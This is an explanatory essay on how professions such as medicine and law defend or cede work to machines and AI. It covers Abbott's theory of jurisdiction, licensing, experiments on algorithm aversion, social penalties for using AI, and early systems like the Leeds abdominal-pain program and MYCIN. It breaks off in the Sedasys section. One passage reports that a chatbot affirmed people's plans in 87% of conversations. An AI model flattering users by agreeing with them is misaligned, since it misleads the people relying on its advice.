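# How Professions Contest or Cede Their Work to AI

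## What a professional jurisdiction is and how it is won or lost

A profession, such as medicine or law, is an occupation whose members apply abstract knowledge to individual cases and claim authority over who may do so. That authority includes some tasks that other people or machines could also do. For example, eye tests often begin with an autorefractor, an instrument that measures within seconds roughly what lenses each eye needs. In the United States, only an optometrist or a physician may write a prescription for glasses, so the autorefractor's printout does not count as one.

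AI systems now do some of the work in medicine, law, therapy and translation that people in those fields considered their own. Some have resisted, some have taken control of the systems, and some have given up the work. Knowing what a profession's control over its work consists of helps explain these differences, and sociologists described this well before chatbots became a concern.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott called the link between a profession and its work a jurisdiction. In his view, what matters is who controls the work, and other occupations are nearly always trying to take it. Older textbooks had instead described professions by their structure: an occupation founds a school, then an association, then sets examinations, gets a licensing law, and writes an ethics code. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998), Abbott compared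 this sequence to an escalator and wrote, "There is no escalator." Librarians had taken most of these steps and, after a century, were still waiting for full professional status. American doctors had taken all of them, yet by the 1990s most were salaried employees whose fees insurers and governments set.

### What professionals do with a case

Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, quotes Abbott's description of a profession's claim to the knowledge to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it". Suppose a tenant tells a lawyer that the landlord has kept the deposit. The lawyer diagnoses a breach of the tenancy agreement, a category the courts recognise, and ignores details with no legal bearing, such as the landlord's rudeness. When the diagnosis doesn't settle what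 to do, the lawyer uses inference to judge, for example, whether the sum justifies the court fee or whether the landlord's story about a damaged carpet will hold up. Treatment is the letter or the lawsuit.

Abbott thought a profession could be vulnerable if its work involved too little inference or too much. If the diagnosis leads straight to the treatment, the work looks routine and a lower-paid worker can learn it. If every case takes long private reasoning, outsiders begin to wonder whether the profession has a method.

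Abstract knowledge lets a profession claim new work. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, highlights his argument that abstraction distinguishes professions from other occupations that compete for work, because it lets their members redefine someone else's problem as a case of their own. Early in the twentieth century, psychiatrists left the mental hospitals where they had started and took over from neurologists the treatment of people then known as neurotic. Some went further and argued that crime was a kind of illness, so the whole criminal justice system should become a mental health system. That claim failed, but it used abstraction in the way Abbott describes.

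Accountants tried to win tax work from lawyers by starting with the hardest part. The legal scholar Nnona describes in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (2006) how they first sought a role in tax litigation, then argued that anyone who could manage litigation could surely manage the easier tax work that lawyers still held.

### Where professions make their claims

A profession claims jurisdiction in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law. Contests mostly start in the workplace, meaning wherever practitioners deal with clients' problems, because a newcomer can work there for some time before anyone objects. Established professions also tend to neglect their less prestigious work. English physicians concentrated on the middle and upper classes, and surgeons and apothecaries built their practices by treating everyone else.

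A newcomer profession argues to the public that its way of thinking suits the problem, and it appeals to whatever the public currently respects. In Nnona's reading, the nineteenth-century law teacher Christopher Langdell did this by presenting law as a science when science was becoming the main source of intellectual prestige. A profession usually turns last to legislatures, courts and agencies, from which it can get a licensing law, a monopoly or the right to bill insurers. Psychologists followed this order. They began by giving tests in a field that psychiatrists dominated, then used the universities to argue for a larger part in diagnosis and treatment, and eventually won approval for third-party payment.

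The arenas often disagree because each has a different audience and changes at a different speed. Statutes and public images stay the same for decades. In an office or a hospital, people learn from whoever they work beside, and assistants end up doing work that officially belongs to their superiors. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986) cites a count of about 75,000 managing clerks in English solicitors' offices in 1939, roughly five for every solicitor, though officially the solicitors did the legal work. Another count, for the 1960s, is much lower. Formal treaties had little effect on who did the work. The American Bar Association signed national agreements with collection agencies in 1937, real estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944, but Abbott set them aside when studying who did what because they had so little to do with the workplace.

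Courts and the public can also disagree over who may do a profession's work. After Arizona's supreme court took a restrictive view of who could practise law, voters amended the state constitution in 1962, by more than four to one, to let real estate agents and title insurance companies prepare the documents for house sales.

The accountants' campaign for joint firms with lawyers went through every arena and shows how a claim can fail. Large accounting firms began pushing into other professional services in the 1980s. In Spain, joint firms operated for years while the law neither permitted nor prohibited them, until a 2001 reform let lawyers form partnerships with some other professions. In the United States, a commission of the American Bar Association recommended in 2000 that lawyers be allowed to share fees with non-lawyers. The association's House of Delegates rejected the proposal, but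 state bars kept debating it. The push stopped after the Enron accounting scandal of late 2001 ruined the accountants' credibility. According to Nnona, the accountants had been winning until then, and what stopped them had almost nothing to do with whether they could do legal work.

### How disputes settle

Abbott called the arrangement in which such a dispute comes to rest a settlement. Most professions would like full control, but, as Abbott put it, "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around". The possibilities are these:

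- Full jurisdiction: one profession controls the work outright. Surgeons decide on operations and perform them.
- Subordination: the incumbent profession stays in charge and others work under its direction, as nurses have mostly done under doctors. Florence Nightingale had planned something else, a freestanding nursing profession that ran the hospital.
- Division of labour: two professions split the work into parts that depend on each other, with neither on top. Lawyers and accountants have shared tax work this way.
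- Intellectual jurisdiction: the incumbent keeps control of the knowledge and lets others practise. Psychiatrists for a time claimed authority over the theory of psychotherapy while psychologists and social workers saw many of the patients.
- Advisory jurisdiction: a profession may interpret or soften what another does, and no more. A hospital chaplain helps a family think about a doctor's advice to stop treatment, and the medical advice remains the doctor's.
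- Client differentiation: different groups do similar work for different people, like the English physicians with their wealthy patients and the apothecaries with the rest.

Countries have settled the dispute over who may prescribe medicines in different ways. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries where nurses could prescribe. Under independent prescribing, a nurse assesses the patient, makes the diagnosis and chooses the drug. If the nurse has enough freedom in that choice, Kroezen and colleagues count this as full jurisdiction for both nurses and doctors, which is a very rare arrangement. Under supplementary prescribing, the two professions divide the labour, with a doctor making the first assessment and diagnosis before the nurse prescribes. Patient group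 directions are written instructions under which a nurse may supply named drugs in a defined situation. A team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses usually writes them, so the team holds the intellectual jurisdiction and the nurse carries out the task.

Kroezen and colleagues also suggest that nurses got wider rights where the aim was efficiency, though with only seven countries the pattern is no more than suggestive. Still, the variation between countries makes it hard to believe that settlements depend only on who is able to do what. In *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) compare Sweden, which had 2.9 nurses per doctor, with Germany, which had 3.0. Despite the similar ratios, Swedish nurses had a lot of autonomy, with district nurses central to primary care, while German nurses worked under doctors' authority throughout.

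### Why new technology reopens the question

In Abbott's system, professions respond to vacancies, meaning work that nobody firmly controls, either because it is new or because something has weakened the incumbent's control. The growth of industry created work for engineers, and the decline of the railways destroyed work for several professions. A profession that moves into a vacancy may leave another behind, so a disturbance can spread from one profession to others, though its effects weaken with distance. A machine can therefore affect a profession that never uses it if it strengthens a rival.

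The same machine can enlarge one part of a profession's work and shrink another. Librarians feared that microfilm would put the Library of Congress in every basement, but libraries used it to extend their own holdings. Cataloguing, by contrast, had been an esoteric skill, and once librarians codified it, it became clerical work within the occupation.

Abbott pointed out that expertise can reside in things and organisations as well as in people. Legal forms have let people do without lawyers for centuries, and printed tables of compound interest contain the skill of whoever worked them out. Writing in 1998, Abbott did not think such things had seriously threatened the professions, since they took over only the most routine work and could not change themselves. That was a fair description of forms and microfilm, but software has since made it outdated. The question of who controls these tools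 has remained more relevant. Lawyers kept control of their citation system and librarians kept control of their reference tools, so these tools strengthened both professions. Abbott was much more worried about commercial databases, which librarians needed but did not own.

Nnona adds that a claim based on an object is weak, because the object can disappear or change beyond recognition, and that claims based on an activity last longer. On this view, computer specialists who base their standing on the computer are in a weaker position than accountants who base theirs on gathering and using financial information.

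These ideas are of doubtful use for forecasting. The 2019 review concludes that one can use Abbott's theory to predict where a contest will break out but not who will win, because the theory gives no way to weigh the many factors against each other. Schönfelder and Nilsen similarly complain that the concept of jurisdiction lacks parameters that can be tested across health systems, so they had to supply their own.

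### Licences, tasks and titles

A licence is the state's permission to do something that the law forbids to others. Applicants must show a minimum level of competence to get one. Licences are usually justified as protecting the public, and this justification is strongest for what economists call credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even afterwards. Few patients, for example, can tell whether they would have recovered without the pills they took. A licence also keeps competitors out, which is one reason professions want them. A licence holder's scope of practice is the set of tasks that the licence legally allows. A dental hygienist may clean teeth but generally may not pull out an adult's molar. Anyone who does reserved work without the licence commits unauthorised practice. The profession itself often makes the complaint, so complaints are a fair record of its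 competitors. Abbott collected such complaints for *Jurisdictional Conflicts* and found that American lawyers mainly competed with corporations, while British lawyers' chief competitor was the state.

The law can reserve a task, a title or both. In Britain anyone may sell advice about what to eat, but only people on an official register may call themselves dietitians. The Dentists Act 1984, by contrast, reserves the task itself, making it an offence for an unregistered person to practise dentistry, whatever they call themselves.

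If the law reserves only a professional title, a company can sell software that does the work as long as it doesn't market the software under that title. If the law reserves the task itself, the company needs a licence holder to take responsibility for the output, or a change in the law. The autorefractor is allowed because the law reserves the prescription but not the measurement.

### Being able and being believed

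"Expertise" can mean that someone is able to do a thing, or that other people accept that they are. Licences are meant to ensure that the two go together, but they don't always. Before the nineteenth century, English physicians ranked far above surgeons, whose trade originated among craftsmen. Nnona attributes the physicians' rank less to superior know-how than to their long entrenchment in powerful social and political circles. Surgeons were making the advances in anatomy and physiology, but they did not gain a recognised share of medicine to match until the nineteenth century. Similarly, Abbott thought the old label "semi-profession", which sociologists gave to nursing, teaching, social work and librarianship, probably had more to do with the difference between men and women than with anything else.

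Most people usually judge advice by the status of the person giving it. A patient who takes a doctor's advice because a doctor gave it, without checking the reasons, is deferring, which is often sensible. People can also defer to a machine or refuse to, and either can be a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine missed. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

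Working with machines can also change the skill itself, and "deskilling" can refer to two different changes. Deskilling of jobs is the redesign of work so that it requires less skill, which is what the American writer Harry Braverman had in mind in the 1970s and roughly what happened to cataloguing. Deskilling of persons is the loss of a skill through disuse, as with a driver who has followed satellite navigation for so long that they can no longer cross their own city without it. Either can happen without the other. An employer can simplify a job and fill it with new people who never had the old skill, so nobody forgets anything. A professional can keep the same job, licence and formal responsibility for the result, but gradually lose the ability to tell whether the result is any good.

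## Experiments on when people follow a machine's advice

Psychologists often measure how far people follow advice with a simple exercise. A person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the person closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

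Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, hears that an adviser thinks it holds 60, and settles on 52. Their guess moved by 12 out of a possible 20, so the weight they gave the advice is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright.

When the adviser is one other person picked at random, the most accurate policy is generally to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People usually give it only 0.30 to 0.35, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). A high weight doesn't prove deference, since the content of the advice may have persuaded the person. To separate deference from persuasion, researchers can give everyone the same advice and change only what they say about its source, so any difference in weight must come from the source.

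### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical formulas beat human judges. Clinical psychologists reacted badly to this finding. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Yet people often still chose human forecasters, and *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies that investigated why.

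In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and interview quality to forecast real former students' success, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Some participants practised on 15 students and learned how far off they had been. Others saw the model's results for 15 students, or saw their own results and the model's side by side. A control group saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

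Betting on the model's forecasts would have earned the average participant $1.78, against $1.38 for betting on their own. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues got the same result when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, although people's errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human, yet the group that saw both was still among the least likely to bet on the model. The effect also held when the human forecaster was a stranger, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the larger human errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

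In three further studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. A professional's right to override a machine may therefore make the machine acceptable even before anyone exercises that right.

### Preferring an algorithm sight unseen

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They showed 202 people a photograph, asked them to guess the person's weight, and then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half read that the figure came from participants in an earlier study, and half that an algorithm had computed it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were accurate, because the figure was an average of the earlier guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30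 among those told it came from people.

The same thing happened when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a society for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to trust human advice more.

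The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm had been right. Neither did Dietvorst's control groups, who preferred the model or were indifferent. Many later writers cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which it had not claimed.

People also rate their own judgment more highly than a stranger's. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let 403 people choose whose estimate would set their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself, and a professional whose work a machine threatens to replace is always comparing the machine with their own judgment.

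Even people who like algorithms underuse them. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's figure drew on estimates from 314 people. One person's guess should count for very little beside that many, so the best weight to give the algorithm's figure was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34.

### Whether experts are right to discount advice

Logg and colleagues then put similar questions to 70 U.S. national security professionals, nearly all of them men, and 301 people from an online work site. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these three events came from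 participants in a forecasting tournament.

The lay participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, less even than the 0.30 typical of people who trust themselves too much, and this made their forecasts less accurate. When the advice seemed to come from people, the two groups forecast about equally well, so the professionals' experience gave them no visible advantage. When it carried the algorithm label, the lay participants did better because only they moved towards the advice.

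Three forecasts are weak evidence for a general rule, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance of cyberattack sanctions, which were imposed on 29 December 2016. The professionals and the online workers also differed in ways other than expertise. Still, other studies have found the same pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse. Logg and colleagues cite one in which attorneys gave less weight to advice on a verdict than law students did. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites field evidence that professionals underuse AI recommendations in hiring, radiology and pretrial courts.

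Experts have good reason to discount advice when they know something the adviser has missed, but in these experiments they mostly discounted it without such knowledge. Professionals also make the opposite mistake of following bad advice, as when a doctor accepts a language model's wrong answer.

### Patients and medical AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human, wanted to pay less for it, and gave less weight to how well automated providers performed. The researchers attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat you as an average case and miss what is particular about you. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when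 the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and objected that people had preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equal records. When participants knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people prefer a human "all else equal". In their view, patients see it as a drawback that a provider is a machine, but enough accuracy can make up for it.

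That leaves little disagreement about the data, and the practical question is now whether patients can find out which provider is more accurate. Medical care is a credence good, meaning patients have trouble judging its quality even after receiving it, so they depend on someone telling them. The people best placed to do so are often the doctors whose work is in question.

Jackson Lu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and seven co-authors later pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, they found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need a personal approach. Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to it if either condition fails. This fits most of the older findings. Estimating a person's weight from a photograph has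 a right answer and needs no personal approach, while a diagnosis feels personal even to someone who accepts that the machine is good at it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They think this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

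### Chatbots that write like professionals

The early experiments gave people a number and a label, whereas a chatbot gives them paragraphs of explanation that they can judge, or think they can judge, for themselves.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 health questions that doctors had already answered on a website. Four physicians judged 44% of the model's answers to be low in accuracy. About 100 members of the public then tried to tell which answers came from a doctor. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right.

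Another group rated the answers without knowing the sources. They trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' (4.26 against 3.85 out of 5). The inaccurate AI answers scored 4.06, not significantly different from the doctors' answers, and participants were about as inclined to follow them. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the 44% can't be applied to current models, but better models won't fix readers' inability to tell good answers from bad ones. However, the participants were only imagining themselves as patients, and someone with a sick child might read more carefully.

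Shekar and colleagues also found that three physicians who knew the sources of the answers rated the AI's lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who didn't know the sources rated the two kinds of answer about the same. The groups were tiny and made up of different people, but the AI label seems to have lowered the ratings, which is the opposite of deference.

Lay people react similarly to the label. *Me vs. the machine?* (2025) reports an experiment in which all participants received the same advice from ChatGPT, but some were told that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic.

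In a later experiment, openly talking to a machine produced the opposite result. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live chat with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The chatbot also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation while the humans wrote about 65.

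Those who talked to the chatbot still gave about the same amount to charity, £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. People may rate an adviser highly simply because they like being agreed with, so high ratings are weak evidence of deference.

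People's preference for a machine's advice also depends on who the human adviser is. Maier's advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities, and people can still prefer human advice when it comes from an expert. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 measures, including readability, safety and fit with the person's situation. The last of these is close to the worry about uniqueness that Longoni and colleagues found among patients.

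### What relying on AI does to a reputation

Unlike a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash at home, a worker who follows a machine's advice may lose standing with people who notice. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and that colleagues do. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of these experiments, in which 1,215 people read about imaginary employees who got help from AI, from a human colleague, or from nobody. Participants judged the AI users lazier, less competent and less diligent than either other group.

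The penalty for using AI depended on who was judging and on the task. When people played hiring managers with a financial stake in the candidate's performance, those who never used AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Researchers at the University of Kent similarly found that people who used AI for social tasks drew more criticism than those who used it to write code or organise schedules.

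Clinicians may think less of a colleague who uses generative AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, to read about a doctor choosing a drug for a patient with diabetes. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 if no AI was involved, 4.99 if the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 if the doctor mainly relied on it. The same clinicians rated such tools as only slightly useful for accuracy (4.30 out of 7). They were volunteers from a single institution in 2024, and opinion may have softened since. Still, the lower ratings matter because patients often depend on referrals from other clinicians.

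The public also rates doctors lower for using AI, though by a smaller margin. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 American adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.71 when the doctor used it for administration, and 3.58 when the doctor used it in choosing treatments. Even administrative use made people less willing to book an appointment.

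It is less clear whether people of lower status are penalized more for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers of identical computer code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (2026) suggests that this is because observers who already expect less of a group take its members' AI use as confirmation. However, Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation and found that none of them mattered. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), the penalty also depended little on who the family doctor was.

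Almog tested whether fear of being penalized for relying on AI changes how people work. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and told them that a personnel specialist would help decide who got better-paid work afterwards. Some were told that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI. The first group switched to the AI's answer about 30.5% of the time and got 79.1% of the images right. When the specialist could also see the switching, those figures fell to 26.2% and 76.4%.

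The workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge their expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI, so hiding their reliance on it gained them nothing under those instructions. Telling them that the specialist had already been assured of their good track records didn't help either. Almog found that they feared showing a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Professionals have more reason for that fear than image sorters do, since on Abbott's account a profession is vulnerable if its work seems to need little inference.

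The fear was also well founded. Almog later had some of the same workers rate one another and tied their pay to the accuracy of the partner they ended up with. They still penalised reliance on the AI, and adopting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than a wrong answer did.

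## Earlier machines that matched professionals and were not adopted

Almog's freelancers gave up some accuracy to look self-reliant. Whole professions have also passed up machines that did well in trials. Pride or a wish to protect income may be the reason, as people often suspect, but it may also be that nobody knows who is responsible for the machine's mistakes, that it takes too long to use, that insurers won't pay for it, or that it is worse than its trial suggested. Four cases are documented well enough to separate some of these causes.

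### Statistical formulas against clinicians

Meehl's 1954 book compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. A parole board, for example, may know a prisoner's age, past convictions and behaviour in prison. Its members can discuss the case and form a judgment, which Meehl called the clinical method. Or a clerk can give each fact a fixed number of points, add them up, and look up how often earlier prisoners with that total reoffended. People may collect the facts in either case, since Meehl compared only how the facts are combined.

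Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's tally of 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one judged relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, analyzed 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. In many of the studies, the two did about equally well. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of them, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The pattern held across kinds of judgment and levels of experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews, which weighs against the idea that meeting the person gives them an edge. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a separate review of 67 mental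 health studies, also found formulas somewhat more accurate, by 13% in its strictest sample.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl found that only 8 of 136 studies favoured the clinicians over the formula. These 8 came from no particular field or type of judge. The clinicians in them tended to get more information than the formula did, and Grove and Meehl thought that this and chance explained why they did better.

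Many clinicians objected that a formula describes groups, while they treat individuals. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone who goes against the odds in each case will make more mistakes in total. Others thought it unnecessary to compare formulas with clinical judgment, since a sensible clinician uses both. But a clinician can't follow both when they disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to either admit or reject the applicant.

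Meehl gave clinicians their best argument. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. Clinicians do notice such exceptions, but judging by the 136 studies, they also see exceptions where there are none.

Practical obstacles explain little of why clinicians kept using their own judgment. Applying a formula took a pencil and a table, and no regulator had to approve it. Grove and Meehl suspected that clinicians feared for their jobs and their self-image. They were parties to the dispute, so their view of their opponents' motives is weak evidence, although it fits the experiments in which people preferred their own forecasts to a better model's. A more mundane explanation is that someone has to build a formula for each kind of decision from records of past outcomes, and in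 about half the studies this would have brought little or no gain in accuracy. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is cheaper, because a clerk can apply it for much less than a clinician charges, but clinicians had no reason to want that saving.

### A program for abdominal pain in Leeds

Sudden severe abdominal pain may mean appendicitis, which needs an operation, or something that will pass by itself. In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues wrote a program that used Bayes' theorem to tell such causes apart. For each possible disease it calculated a score:

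score = share of patients who have the disease × share of those patients with the first finding × share with the second finding, and so on

It then divided each score by the total of all the scores to get a probability. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 patients have appendicitis and 60 have harmless pain. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen occurs in 80% of the appendicitis patients and 20% of the others, so 32 of the 44 tender patients have appendicitis, a 73% chance. If vomiting occurs in 70% of the appendicitis patients and 35% of the others, a tender patient who has also vomited has an 84% chance. The method assumes that the findings are independent of each other within each disease, which is rarely quite true.

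de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested the program on 304 patients as they came in. The program's diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient, a difference of about 37 patients. According to a later commentary by Hasman, the test took place in the professorial surgical unit of the General Infirmary in Leeds, so the program was not competing with weak doctors. It did depend on them, though, because doctors still had to examine the patient and elicit the signs. De Dombal and colleagues themselves expected such a system to make a practical difference in only a small percentage of cases.

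*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) tested whether frequencies collected in Leeds held elsewhere and whether doctors at other hospitals would use the program. The study covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, and compared a period before the system arrived with a period when doctors could use it. Doctors used it in about 75% of possible cases and mostly liked it. The accuracy of their initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half.

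Some of that gain may have had little to do with the program's calculations. Doctors examine patients more carefully when they must record a fixed set of findings for each one, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate this effect from the program's. This would hardly have mattered to a hospital manager in 1986, since patients did better either way.

Yet the program never became a normal part of emergency surgery. The multicentre trial makes professional opposition an unlikely cause, at least among the doctors who tried it, and no law prevented its use. The remaining explanation is the routine work of keeping such a system going after the researchers leave, since someone has to enter the findings, maintain the computer and update the disease frequencies. This explanation is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the program worked.

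### MYCIN and the infectious disease specialists

Researchers at Stanford University developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so they must guess the likely organisms and choose drugs that cover them. MYCIN did this with several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. Under one rule, finding a rod-shaped bacterium of a certain staining type in a patient with weakened defences counted as moderate evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

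An early test of MYCIN on blood infections went well, but *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that the results were hard to interpret because the judges knew which recommendations came from the program and the specialists disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the sources from the judges. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases. One plan came from MYCIN, and the other nine came from five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside meningitis experts then judged whether each plan was acceptable.

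Eight experts judged each prescriber's plans for ten cases, for a total of 80 verdicts per prescriber. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable in 52 of the 80, or 65%. The five specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also never left out a drug for an organism that needed treating.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two verdicts out of 80, so it was probably about as good as the specialists. Experts who didn't know whose plans they were judging rejected more than a third of the best specialist's. If specialists disagree that much, a hospital doctor has no obvious standard for deciding whether a program is good enough, and can easily find an expert who would have done something else.

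MYCIN never entered routine use. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, suggests one reason. The doctor sat at a terminal and typed answers to the program's questions one at a time. These facts were already in the chart, so the doctor was copying them out while a patient who might have meningitis waited for treatment. Language models can now read the chart itself, which removes most of this work. MYCIN also covered only a few kinds of infection, and someone would have had to revise its rules with every new antibiotic.

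MYCIN's inconvenience and narrow coverage are well documented, and they would have been enough to keep it off the wards. Writers often blame liability, and a doctor could reasonably have asked who would be responsible if it recommended the wrong drug, but MYCIN didn't get far enough for a patient or a court to raise the question. Doctors didn't organise against it either, since nobody was selling it to their hospitals.

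### Sedasys and the right to give propofol

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon built and sold Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations of the stomach. It delivered propofol, an anaesthetic that acts and wears off quickly. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses it, so the drug's American label restricts its use to people trained in general anaesthesia, mostly anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists. Without one of them in the room, a nurse usually gives midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid, under the direction of the gastroenterologist doing the examination.

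Professions had fought over this restriction before the machine existed. When the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned to change propofol's label in 2005, three anaesthesiologists testified before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005), they were the only witnesses, and all three wanted to keep the warning.

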